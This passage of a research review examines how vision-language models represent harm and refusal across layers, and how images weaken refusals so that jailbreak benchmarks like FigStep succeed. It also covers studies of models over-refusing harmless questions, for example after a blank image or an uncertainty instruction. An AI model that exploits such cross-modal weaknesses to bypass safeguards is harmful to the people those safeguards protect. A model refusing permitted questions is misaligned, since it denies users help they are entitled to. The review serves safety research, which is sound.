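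They also found that, on prompts about physical harm, bypassing the MLP blocks in layers 16 to 18 raised attack success much more than making the attention even. Wang and colleagues searched only attention heads, so they could not have detected a safety mechanism in the MLP blocks. Weng and colleagues' results for text models also suggest that a search limited to attention heads may find where the model gathers information for a refusal but miss where it produces the refusal.

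### Early information or an early judgement?

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that safety perception comes before semantic understanding. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, disrupting some attention heads affects refusals, and these heads come before the layers where harmful and harmless prompts cluster most clearly. The early head in Llama-2-7B-Chat makes this more credible, because MiniGPT-v2 uses a Llama-2 language model. The evidence is much weaker for Qwen-VL, where disrupting the heads had a smaller effect and the chosen layers are adjacent.

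The claim that the model judges safety before it understands the prompt is an interpretation. Disrupting a head at layer 2 could prevent a refusal even if the model didn't decide whether to refuse until layer 25, because that decision could depend on information from layer 2. For example, the head might help identify the word "drink", which the model later combines with a picture of bleach. The head would then contribute to both understanding and safety.

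A stricter test would identify the layer at which the model's refusal is determined. Researchers could take matched prompts that differ only in what the picture and question mean together, then copy internal states from the dangerous version into the harmless one, one layer at a time. If states copied from layers after the model has combined text and picture still caused refusals, understanding would have had time to influence the decision. The stronger claim, that the refusal is determined before understanding, would have much better support if only states from earlier layers caused refusals.

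In the fine-tuned version of MiniGPT-v2, the gap between the chosen safety and fused layers is six layers, compared with two in the original. Attack success fell from 98.9% to 49.8% on MM-SafetyBench and from 93.4% to 7.2% on VLGuard, but remained at 93.4% on FigStep. The two drops are the opposite of what we would expect if a larger gap made a model less safe. However, fine-tuning changed much else, including accuracy on COCO-VQA, which dropped from 76.4% to 42.8%, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the gap.

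## How an image changes the safety signal across layers

A vision-language model may refuse a request written entirely in text but answer it when an image supplies part of the request. Comparing the model's hidden states for the two versions can show where they diverge. The image might make the safety signal appear in later layers, weaken it, or change its direction so that the layers that produce refusals don't respond to it. These problems would need different remedies, but they can look the same on a plot.

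### Tracking refusal words with HiddenDetect

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how close a model's hidden state is to refusal words at each layer. They started their list of refusal words with frequent ones, such as "sorry", from replies to harmful prompts that included images. They then applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt and added any new refusal words among the five highest-scoring words at each layer. They repeated this step until they found few new ones.

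The final list has 20 entries. A few are apologetic, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but more than half describe danger or wrongdoing, such as "deadly", "illegal" and "criminal". A high score can therefore mean that the model represents the prompt as harmful, whether or not it is about to refuse.

These words define a refusal vector, and the signal $F_l$ at layer $l$ is its cosine with the last token's logit-lens scores.

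To choose which layers to use, Jiang and colleagues averaged the signal over six unsafe prompts and six safe ones, then took the difference:

$$G_l = \bar{F}_l^{\,\text{unsafe}} - \bar{F}_l^{\,\text{safe}}.$$

This gap tended to grow in the middle layers and shrink towards the end. They found the first and last layers where it was larger than at the final layer, and kept everything between them. In LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, a model from 2024, this gave layers 16 to 29 of 32 (50% to 91% of the depth). A prompt's score is the area under its signal curve between the first chosen layer $a$ and the last chosen layer $b$:

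$$\text{score} = \sum_{l=a}^{b-1}\frac{F_l + F_{l+1}}{2}.$$

The detector flags a prompt as unsafe if its score passes a threshold. In the paper's illustration, a malicious prompt has cosines of −0.001, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.014 at five layers, and a harmless one has −0.002, 0.005, 0.006, 0.007 and 0.006. If the range covers all five layers, the malicious prompt scores 0.0515 and the harmless one scores 0.0200.

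The table gives the detector's AUROC on two text tests and two image tests. GradSafe, which analyses a model's gradients, had the highest average among the competing methods.

| Model | XSTest (text) | FigStep text | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep images | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
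| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

The near-perfect scores on MM-SafetyBench may partly reflect differences in prompt style, because all the safe prompts in the image tests came from another source, MM-Vet. At least three of the six unsafe prompts used to choose the layers also follow the formats of MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. Scores are lower on XSTest, which is a fairer test because its safe and unsafe prompts come from the same suite.

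The choice of layers matters a lot for FigStep images. In a separate comparison, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502, or chance, with only the remaining ones. Jiang and colleagues also applied the scaling test from Li and colleagues' study of text models to LLaVA. When they multiplied the weights of the chosen layers by 1.1, the number of harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 33 to 47. They didn't scale any earlier layers, so the test can't show that the chosen layers affect refusal more than earlier ones do.

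### Later peaks and lower peaks

Jiang and colleagues then compared the signal for direct and indirect versions of harmful requests, each with and without a generated image. The signal was strong at every layer for direct requests, even with an image. It was weaker and peaked later for indirect requests, and adding an image delayed the peak further.

They report a strong correlation between the layer where the signal peaks and attack success, but they give no coefficient and rely on a plot of the signal for the four kinds of request. There are so few cases, and the later peaks are also lower, so the plot can't show whether the layer or the height of the peak matters. They suggest the peak is delayed because the model first has to turn the picture and the question into something equivalent to a direct request in words. They offer this as an analogy with indirect text prompts and don't test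 it separately.

The delay also applies only to refusal words, as measured by the logit lens. Jiang and colleagues plotted FigStep prompts against harmless ones and found that the FigStep prompts had started to move towards refusal by layer 10 (31% of the depth), although the two groups were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24 (69% to 75%). Some information about harm may therefore exist well before the refusal signal peaks.

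The next table uses invented values to show how three effects can look alike. Each row gives the strength of a safety signal along the direction researchers found with text prompts.

| Version of the request | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Onset (4 or more) | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 |
| With image, later signal | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
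| With image, half as strong | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| With image, turned by 60° | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |

The onset moves from layer 2 to layer 3 in all three image versions, but only one has a delay, and its peak distinguishes it from the other two. The weak signal and the turned signal give identical numbers because a 60° turn halves the measured strength (the cosine of 60° is 0.5). Researchers would have to train a new probe on prompts with images to tell these two apart. That probe would measure the turned signal at full strength and the weak one still at half strength.

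HiddenDetect reports the layer where the signal peaks, which is better evidence of a delay than the layer where it first crosses a threshold. But when a curve is almost flat, small fluctuations determine where its peak falls. The method also uses the same refusal vector for every prompt, so it can't detect a signal in another direction.

### Image states that don't match text states

According to *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the layers that trigger refusals learned to do so from text, and they fail to recognize toxic content in an image because its hidden states differ from those of an equivalent text.

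The researchers collected 20,531 images of subjects such as guns, blood and alcohol, and had LLaVA-NeXT write a caption for each. They gave each model either the image or the caption and asked it to describe the toxic content. Averaged over seven categories, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic reply for 75% of the captions but only 5% of the images. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, the figures were 33% and 1%. The language model that LLaVA was built on, Mistral-7B, scored 34% on the captions, so image training had hardly changed its response to text. (Zong and colleagues had found a clear weakening in other models.)

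The large gap between captions and images is somewhat hard to interpret. It isn't obvious that a model should refuse to describe a photograph of a cigarette. A caption also names the object, while the model has to recognize it in the picture.

To locate the layers that trigger refusals, Xu and colleagues told the models to begin with "Sorry" if the input was toxic. They used the logit lens to calculate how much each word's probability grew from one layer to the next:

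$$D_l(x) = \log\frac{P_l(x)}{P_{l-1}(x)}.$$

The chosen layer was the first where the probability of an apologetic word grew by a larger factor than that of any other word. This measure can pick out words that are still very unlikely. If "sorry" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, it has grown a thousandfold, while a word that rises from 10% to 50% has grown only fivefold, although the model is much more likely to produce the second word.

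The researchers blocked attention to the toxic words in captions, five layers at a time. Refusals fell most when they blocked it in the layers that the measure had identified, which supports their choice of layers. The last token's attention to those words also peaked in these layers.

At the same layers, the hidden states of images and their captions were much less similar than their scores from CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text, would suggest. This comparison is weak evidence of a mismatch because cosine similarities from different models aren't on a common scale. Nikankin and colleagues found that image states approach text states only in later layers, which is more direct evidence.

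Xu and colleagues then added the average state of a caption to the state of every image token. This made the models refuse toxic images more often, especially when it was added in the layers that trigger refusals. Those layers can therefore act on text-like information even at image token positions. But the intervention also gives the model the caption's content, so it doesn't show that the original image states contained the same information in a form those layers couldn't use.

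Their remedy, called TGA, trains the model to give an image and its caption similar states at every layer. For each training image, it also retrieves a related text from a large collection and places it before the image. Let $\bar I_l$, $\bar C_l$ and $\bar R_l$ be the average states at layer $l$ for the image, the caption and the retrieved text. The added training loss is

$$L = \sum_l \left[-\cos(\bar I_l,\bar C_l) + \log\left(1+e^{\cos(\bar R_l,\bar C_l)-\cos(\bar I_l,\bar C_l)}\right)\right].$$

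The first term brings the image closer to its caption. The second penalizes the model when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, which discourages it from copying the retrieved text.

With Mistral-7B as the language model, TGA avoided toxic replies for an average of 21% of the images, compared with 1% for LLaVA-1.6. That 21% is about 63% of the language model's rate on captions. TGA scored close to comparable models on general vision tests. The collection of retrieved texts includes 5,000 toxic ones, which could help the model by describing the harm in words. But TGA outperformed LLaVA-1.5 even without retrieved text, so those texts can't fully explain its advantage.

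### A shift that comes with any image

An image can also change the hidden states in a way that has little to do with its content. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, compared two changes at each layer. One, $m^{(l)}$, is the shift caused by adding an image to a prompt. The other, $s^{(l)}$, is the shift from unsafe towards safe prompts. If

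$$\cos\left(m^{(l)}, s^{(l)}\right) > 0,$$

the image moves the prompt towards the safe side. Even blank images did this, so at least part of the shift comes from the presence of an image. The researchers conclude that it makes models mistake unsafe instructions for safe ones.

This kind of shift can look like a weaker signal. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 along a harm direction, harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses above 6. If adding any image lowers both scores by 5, the harmful prompts score 5 and the model answers them. The two groups are still 8 apart, so a detector with a lower threshold could separate them perfectly. A shift like this would not change AUROC, so HiddenDetect's high AUROC on image prompts is compatible with it.

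More recent results show that a blank image can raise or lower refusals. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to 100 harmless questions on sensitive topics and left the text unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the questions without the image and 63% with it. Refusals rose from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On neutral requests, the image changed refusal rates by at most 2 percentage points for all three models.

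Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, refused about 30 points more of the sensitive questions with an image attached, and this held in three runs. In one experiment, it refused 54% without an image and between 73% and 86% with a blank one, with larger images causing more refusals. Adding a similar number of irrelevant text tokens didn't raise refusals above 54%, so a longer input can't explain the increase. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the previous generation, didn't show this effect.

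In Pixtral-12B, the blank picture had the opposite effect on safety, raising the success rate of harmful requests from 48% to 81%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also saw safety loosen by 39 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The shift towards the safe side that Zou and colleagues describe therefore can't be a general property of vision-language models. These experiments measured only replies, so they don't show which layers are responsible.

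### Refusal follows the text more than the image

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of text and image in ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It combines 472 harmful topics with three kinds of request and eight image conditions, and uses GPT-4o to judge whether each reply is a refusal. One kind, the neutral request, is for the steps of an activity in the picture, so only the image can reveal the harm. The table gives the refusal rates for six of the models.

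| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Harmful request, harmful image | Neutral request, harmful image | Neutral request, harmful text in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
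| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Adding an image usually makes little difference to whether a model refuses an openly harmful request. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an exception, refusing 13.8 percentage points less often with a harmful image. In about half the cases where the image changed a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more often with any image, even a blank one.

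With the neutral request, all ten models refused more often when the picture contained harmful text than when it showed a harmful scene, but Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-31B still refused about 89% of the harmful scenes. So the near-total failures that Xu and colleagues found in earlier models don't occur in every newer one, although the two studies used different requests.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that drive refusals. They used probes to select candidates, then replaced each candidate's activation on harmful prompts with its average on safe ones. They kept a neuron if this reduced the probability of a refusal significantly more than the same change to control neurons. To find backup neurons, they silenced these neurons and repeated the search twice.

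For text, they found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, mainly in the MLP blocks of the middle layers in the five models they plotted. For images, they found at most nine. Silencing the text neurons reduced refusals of openly harmful requests by an average of 43 points, and refusals of harmful scenes with a neutral request by 20. Silencing the image neurons had no consistent effect on either. So the neurons found with text also help the models refuse harmful images, which is evidence against two completely separate safety systems. (In some models, silencing them mainly removed standard refusal phrases, so these neurons may affect wording more than the decision.)

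The paper also claims that safety information lies in about five directions for text and at least 50 for images. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B give little support for such a sharp contrast. Removing five text directions at layer 12 of 28 (43% of the depth) reduced refusals by only 5 points, compared with 1 point for removing five random directions.

At layer 20 (71%), removing 50 image directions reduced refusals by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random directions. Removing only the top image direction reduced refusals by 30 points, compared with 5 for a random one. The top direction's effect beyond the random baseline was therefore 25 points, nearly as large as the 28 points for all 50.

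### When visual information and refusal coexist

A model could fail to refuse because visual information never reaches the layers that produce the reply. This is hard to test from hidden states, as research on the opposite behaviour, unnecessary refusal, shows. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three models not to answer questions about photographs if they were uncertain. On the VQA-v2 test, Qwen3-VL-8B then declined 32% of the questions, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B 13% and Phi-3-Vision 44%. Without the instruction, none declined more than 7%.

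To measure visual influence at layer $l$, the researchers compared the logit-lens score of the reply's first word for the original picture with its score for a corrupted one:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{original}} - z_l^{\text{corrupted}}.$$

The picture's influence continued through the layers even when the model refused to answer. The paper concludes that the models could still identify the answer. But if the reply begins with a refusal, $V_l$ shows only that the picture affects the refusal, and the model may be unable to identify the answer.

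In Qwen3-VL, the hidden states for answering and declining began to diverge in the middle layers. They diverged less in LLaVA and largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision. In all three models, shifting the states along a refusal direction had the most effect in later layers.

When Gupta and Chakraborty suppressed this direction in Qwen3-VL, the model declined only 9% of the VQA-v2 questions, and its correct answers rose from 63% to 81%. This supports their claim that the model could often have answered correctly. The result on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture, doesn't support it, because correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, about what random guessing would produce. These experiments used only harmless questions, so they don't show whether a dangerous picture influences the layers in the same way.

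### One picture, two wordings

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao et al.) studies cross-modal safety drift, the loss of safety when a picture makes harmless wording dangerous, as in the bleach prompt. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the danger was in the text, but to only 53.3% when it was in the picture.

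The researchers inspected 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the reply ignored the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to it but raised no safety concern. For example, it identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. Most of these failures therefore can't be explained by the model completely missing the relevant object.

Xiao and colleagues paired the same unsafe image and intention with two wordings, one openly harmful and one harmless. They projected the models' internal states onto two axes, one for refusal and one for other aspects of meaning. The states for the two wordings were close on the meaning axis but clearly separate on the refusal axis at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B (61% of the depth) and layer 30 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B (63%).

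This looks like a weaker refusal signal for the same meaning. But one axis can't capture everything a prompt means, so being close on it doesn't prove the model understood both versions equally well. The plots also follow HiddenDetect's method, and if the refusal axis includes that method's words for danger and crime, openly harmful wording could raise the score through vocabulary alone.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest that the models attend too little to danger in images. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful image tokens received 3.0% of the attention to the image. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image can have hundreds of tokens, and only a few may show the danger.

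Their intervention is more informative. They subtracted the average hidden state for dangerous text-image combinations that the model answered from the average for openly harmful text that it refused. Adding this difference to the hidden state at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B (44% of the depth) increased the model's tendency to refuse dangerous combinations much more than its tendency to refuse harmless questions. The same happened at layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B (31%). In both models, this layer comes just before those where adding a general refusal direction had the largest effect.

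The researchers then refined the direction to change replies to harmless questions less. On SIUO, where the text and the image are each safe alone, the refined direction reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe replies from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the improvement didn't come only from more refusals. ShiftDC, a correction based on Zou and colleagues' work, reduced unsafe replies only to 42.5%. On another set of individually safe texts and images, ShiftDC raised the attack success rate from 56.7% to 86.5%.

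The later layers of Qwen3-VL-8B can therefore produce safe replies to many of these prompts if they receive a stronger safety signal at layer 16. The intervention doesn't show why the signal was too weak there. The model may not have connected the text with the image by that layer, or it may have connected them without representing the combination as dangerous.

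## Feeding later representations back into earlier layers

If a model answers dangerous requests because it understands them too late, making that understanding available in earlier layers should lead it to refuse more of them. Researchers can test this kind of explanation by back-patching, which means copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and running the model from there. Back-patching has improved answers to some questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues built a safety method on a similar idea, but they added a trained classifier, which makes their results harder to interpret.

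### Two-step questions in text

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced back-patching to study how text models combine two facts. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. The researchers collected questions where a model could give each fact separately but failed to combine them.

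Researchers located each fact by copying hidden states into another prompt that made the model name what each state represented. When LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, the intermediate answer (such as John Lennon) first appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 on average (28% of the depth), and the final answer at layer 16.2 (51%). In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 8.9 when the model was right and 11.9 when it was wrong. In LLaMA 2 7B, it appeared almost no later when the model was wrong.

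Biran and colleagues suggest that the intermediate answer sometimes arrives after the layers that could supply the second fact. To test this, they ran the same prompt twice. On the second run, they replaced the state of one token $i$ at a target layer $l_t$ with its own state from a later source layer $l_s$:

$$h_i^{(l_t)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l_s)}, \qquad l_t < l_s.$$

For 32% to 66% of the questions the models had answered wrongly, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is a generous criterion, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of questions would still have at least one pair that did so.

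For the last token in LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching succeeded most often when the source was a late layer and the target an early one, as the explanation predicts. The result is good evidence that many failures can be repaired, but it doesn't show that any fixed pair of layers would improve accuracy. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work.

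### Copying image tokens backwards

Nikankin and colleagues found that image states resemble the states of equivalent text only in later layers. They therefore copied the states of all image tokens from later layers into earlier layers, either one, three or five layers at a time, and kept the best combination for each model and task. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with the text versions.

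The gains varied widely, as these three tasks show.

| Model | Order of coloured objects | Factual recall | Mood of a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.6 points | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | +4.0 | +2.4 | +17.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.5 | +1.8 | +5.5 |

If the average covers all 15 combinations of model and task, Pixtral's gain on the mood task accounts for about a quarter of the total improvement. The best layers to copy between also varied. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the best copy was from layer 15 to layer 5 (54% to 18% of the depth) for mood and from layer 18 to layer 15 (64% to 54%) for coloured objects.

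The search covered hundreds of combinations for each model. If the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layers and to measure the gain, some of the smaller improvements could be due to chance. But accuracy also rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points, depending on the model, on 3,000 questions from VQA-v2.

Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which alone might explain the gains. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions of the tasks, where the states are already in text form. The gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This comparison favours images somewhat, because the models had less room to improve on text. On the text version of arithmetic, for example, Qwen2-VL-7B could gain at most 0.8 points.

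Repeating the procedure provides better evidence against the extra-processing explanation. Rounds after the first lowered accuracy for all but one combination of model and task. Nikankin and colleagues think the copied states become less and less like those the early layers learned to process.

### Why factual recall improved so little

On factual recall, the text control gained more from back-patching than the image version did for over half of the layer pairs in both Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Yet the task should be an ideal case for back-patching, since a model has to recognise a landmark before it can recall which country it is in. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model may need more processing at the question tokens to identify what is in the picture.

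*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in 14 vision-language models, comparing their factual recall from pictures with their text-only performance. Eleven recalled fewer facts when a picture replaced the subject's name, even though they had identified the subject correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its language model.

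The researchers trained probes to identify a picture's subject from the states of the question tokens. In three LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose factual recall had suffered little or not at all, accuracy was high in all layers. These results fit the explanation that some models identify the subject too late to use the early MLP blocks that retrieve facts about it.

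To test it, Venhoff and colleagues took, for each LLaVA model, 100 questions that it had got wrong and its language model had answered correctly. They ran the language model with the subject's name in the text, then copied its early MLP outputs into the LLaVA model. This recovered 35% of the difference in accuracy, compared with 13% for back-patching the image tokens and 16% for copying the MLP outputs to random positions.

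So back-patching did slightly worse than an arbitrary placement of the right information. That doesn't refute the timing explanation, because the experiment was poorly suited to testing it. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the copied states went into layers 13 to 23 of 40 (33% to 58% of the depth), so they never reached the early MLP blocks. The states also came from image tokens, while the probes had detected the subject at the question tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also used one fixed set of layers per model, so their 13% isn't comparable with a gain from the best of hundreds of settings.

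A model can also send a late result back to its first layer by writing it out as text. When Venhoff and colleagues asked the models to reason in words before answering, accuracy rose from 28% to 37% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 36% to 48% in Pixtral-12B. Accuracy fell by one point in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which often gave less structured responses.

### When a later state can't help

Back-patching can work only if the later state contains something useful that the earlier one lacks. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) question whether this is true of image tokens. In the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, image states changed little from one layer to the next. Even between layers 14 and 15, their cosine similarity was about 0.91. Replacing the image states in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4 hardly changed the model's predictions, while doing the same with text states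 changed them drastically.

However, a cosine of 0.91 is an angle of about 24 degrees, and several such changes could add up. The replacement test may also have been done too late in the network to matter, since the image could influence the reply in only a few remaining layers. Putting the early image states into the middle layers had a larger effect.

The target layer also has to come early enough. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, gave seven models blurred, noisy or dark photographs that made them answer wrongly. They then replaced the image states with states from a clean copy of the photograph. Replacing them in early layers often restored the right answer, but beyond a certain layer, which differed between models, the replacement lost more than half its effect. They also tested probes and the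 logit lens in five of the models, and both could still read information beyond that layer.

Bhutani and colleagues predicted this limit to within about 1.5 layers on average by finding where the model no longer depended on the image. Researchers could use this prediction to choose target layers in advance instead of searching for the best pair afterwards.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) gives another reason copying might fail. The middle layers of three vision-language models encoded answers that the models didn't give in their replies, but standard patching of whole layers found no causal link between these encoded answers and the replies.

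### How SASA works

Self-Aware Safety Augmentation (SASA) applies a similar idea to safety. It uses the fused layer and the safety layer that Wang and colleagues chose for each model, such as layers 15 and 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For every token, SASA replaces the safety-layer state $h_s$ with its projection onto the fused-layer state $h_f$:

$$h_s' = \frac{h_s \cdot h_f}{h_f \cdot h_f}\,h_f.$$

Suppose $h_s = (4,3)$ and $h_f = (1,2)$. Their inner product is $4 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 10$, and the squared length of $h_f$ is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The new state is $2 \times (1,2) = (2,4)$.

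The result is always a multiple of the fused state, and the safety state only determines the scale. A safety state of $(10,0)$ would also give $(2,4)$. Even the scale may matter little, because each layer in models like LLaVA-1.5 rescales its input before the attention heads use it. SASA is therefore close to ordinary back-patching, although Wang and colleagues describe it as enriching the safety layer with semantic information.

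It's also unclear how much of this information reaches the safety heads. If SASA replaces the output of layer 13, the heads in that layer have already run, and layer 14 is the first to use the new state. Many of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified are in even earlier layers, so they never process the fused state.

After the projection, the model continues to its final layer and calculates a score for every possible first word of the reply. A logistic regression classifier uses these scores to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful, and the system rejects the prompt if that probability exceeds 0.5. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 180 harmful and 150 harmless examples, without changing the model's weights.

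### Who does the refusing?

The first three columns of results give attack success rates, and the last three give accuracy on harmless tasks.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard | FigStep | MM-Vet | COCO-VQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 98.93% | 93.44% | 99.40% | 19.72% | 76.40% | 59.84% |
| with SASA | 1.29% | 9.91% | 0% | 17.16% | 76.40% | 59.58% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.86% | 93.40% | 95.20% | 21.10% | 74.40% | 75.26% |
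| with SASA | 0.64% | 5.25% | 0% | 20.26% | 74.10% | 75.26% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 91.49% | 61.90% | 94.00% | 29.82% | 79.80% | 76.10% |
| with SASA | 0.09% | 5.84% | 0% | 28.23% | 79.80% | 76.10% |

SASA works very well as a filter on these tests and reduces accuracy only slightly. It did about as well on Qwen2.5-VL, where attack success fell from 97.2% to 0% on MM-SafetyBench and from 82.9% to 8.3% on VLGuard.

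But these figures don't show that the models themselves became more likely to refuse. The classifier issues the rejections, and its accuracy accounts for every SASA result in the table:

$$\text{attack success with SASA} = \text{original attack success} \times \text{share of harmful prompts missed}.$$

For LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, the classifier missed 5.62% of harmful prompts, and 93.40% of 5.62% is 5.25%. On the harmless MM-Vet task, the classifier accepted 96% of prompts, and 96% of the original 21.10% accuracy is 20.26%. All 18 SASA figures fit this calculation to two decimal places. Wang and colleagues may have calculated them this way instead of generating new replies after the projection. Either way, the table gives no separate evidence of how the projection affects the model's own replies.

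### What the projection adds to a plain probe

To measure the projection's contribution, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the output of the unmodified models. The table shows the accuracy of this plain probe, followed by SASA's.

| Model | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 86.76% → 89.39% | 98.68% → 98.70% | 69.72% → 87.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.19% → 94.38% | 97.46% → 99.35% | 87.50% → 96.00% |
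| Qwen-VL | 82.11% → 90.56% | 99.81% → 99.90% | 77.98% → 94.67% |

The projection made the classifier much better at recognising harmful VLGuard prompts in LLaVA-1.5, and at accepting harmless MM-Vet prompts in all three models. On MM-SafetyBench, the plain probe already caught nearly everything. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained directly on the fused layer. If such a classifier did equally well, the benefit would come from reading the fused state, and sending it back to an earlier layer would be unnecessary.

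Tests with other layers in Qwen-VL are more informative about order. Wang and colleagues projected from layer 7 (22% of the depth) as well as from layer 18, the model's fused layer.

| Projection in Qwen-VL | VLGuard | MM-Vet | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 to layer 17 | 90.56% | 94.67% | 98.46% |
| Layer 18 to layer 16 | 95.83% | 78.00% | 98.21% |
| Layer 7 to layer 6 | 85.62% | 86.90% | 96.53% |
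| Layer 7 to layer 5 | 90.31% | 69.05% | 95.78% |
| Layer 7 forward to layer 9 | 78.00% | 90.48% | 95.74% |

Projecting from layer 7 to layer 6 still gave 96.5% accuracy and beat the plain probe on both VLGuard and MM-Vet, so at least part of the improvement doesn't depend on understanding from the middle of the network. Projecting forward, from layer 7 to layer 9, gave 95.7%, even though this sends information from an earlier layer to a later one, the opposite of what the explanation requires.

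Layer 18 gave the best overall results, which somewhat supports Wang and colleagues' choice. However, the settings with the highest VLGuard scores tend to have the lowest MM-Vet scores, so some of the differences may reflect how readily the classifier labels a prompt harmful rather than how well it tells harmful and harmless prompts apart.

### Matched prompts and unseen datasets

Wang and colleagues' best evidence that SASA doesn't just detect superficial differences is its accuracy on the structurally similar pairs. It correctly classified 93% to 96% of the VLGuard prompts and 95% to 99% of the MM-SafetyBench pairs.

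The advantage over the plain probe is less convincing. On the VLGuard pairs, the projection raised MiniGPT-v2's accuracy from 70.9% to 93.1%, but its AUROC only from 91.1% to 93.3%. For Qwen-VL, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7%, but AUROC rose only from 92.1% to 92.3%. The plain probe must therefore have ranked the prompts almost as well. With only ten training examples, its main problem may have been a badly placed cut-off.

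LLaVA-1.5 is the exception, with the projection raising AUROC from 50% to 98.2%. The plain probe's accuracy and F1 score are exactly what it would get by labelling every prompt harmful if 90.3% of the test prompts were harmful. This improvement is the clearest sign that the projection can make harm easier to detect, although the plain probe may have failed because of a problem in its training.

Wang and colleagues tested SASA's classifier on unseen data by training it on VLGuard and applying it to MM-SafetyBench, where it was more than 80% accurate. They also report 100% accuracy on FigStep for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, but FigStep contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that rejected everything would also score 100%. The MM-SafetyBench result is more useful, but they describe this test only for the classifier trained with the projection. Without a comparison, it can't show whether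 the projection helps the classifier generalise.

### Testing refusal itself

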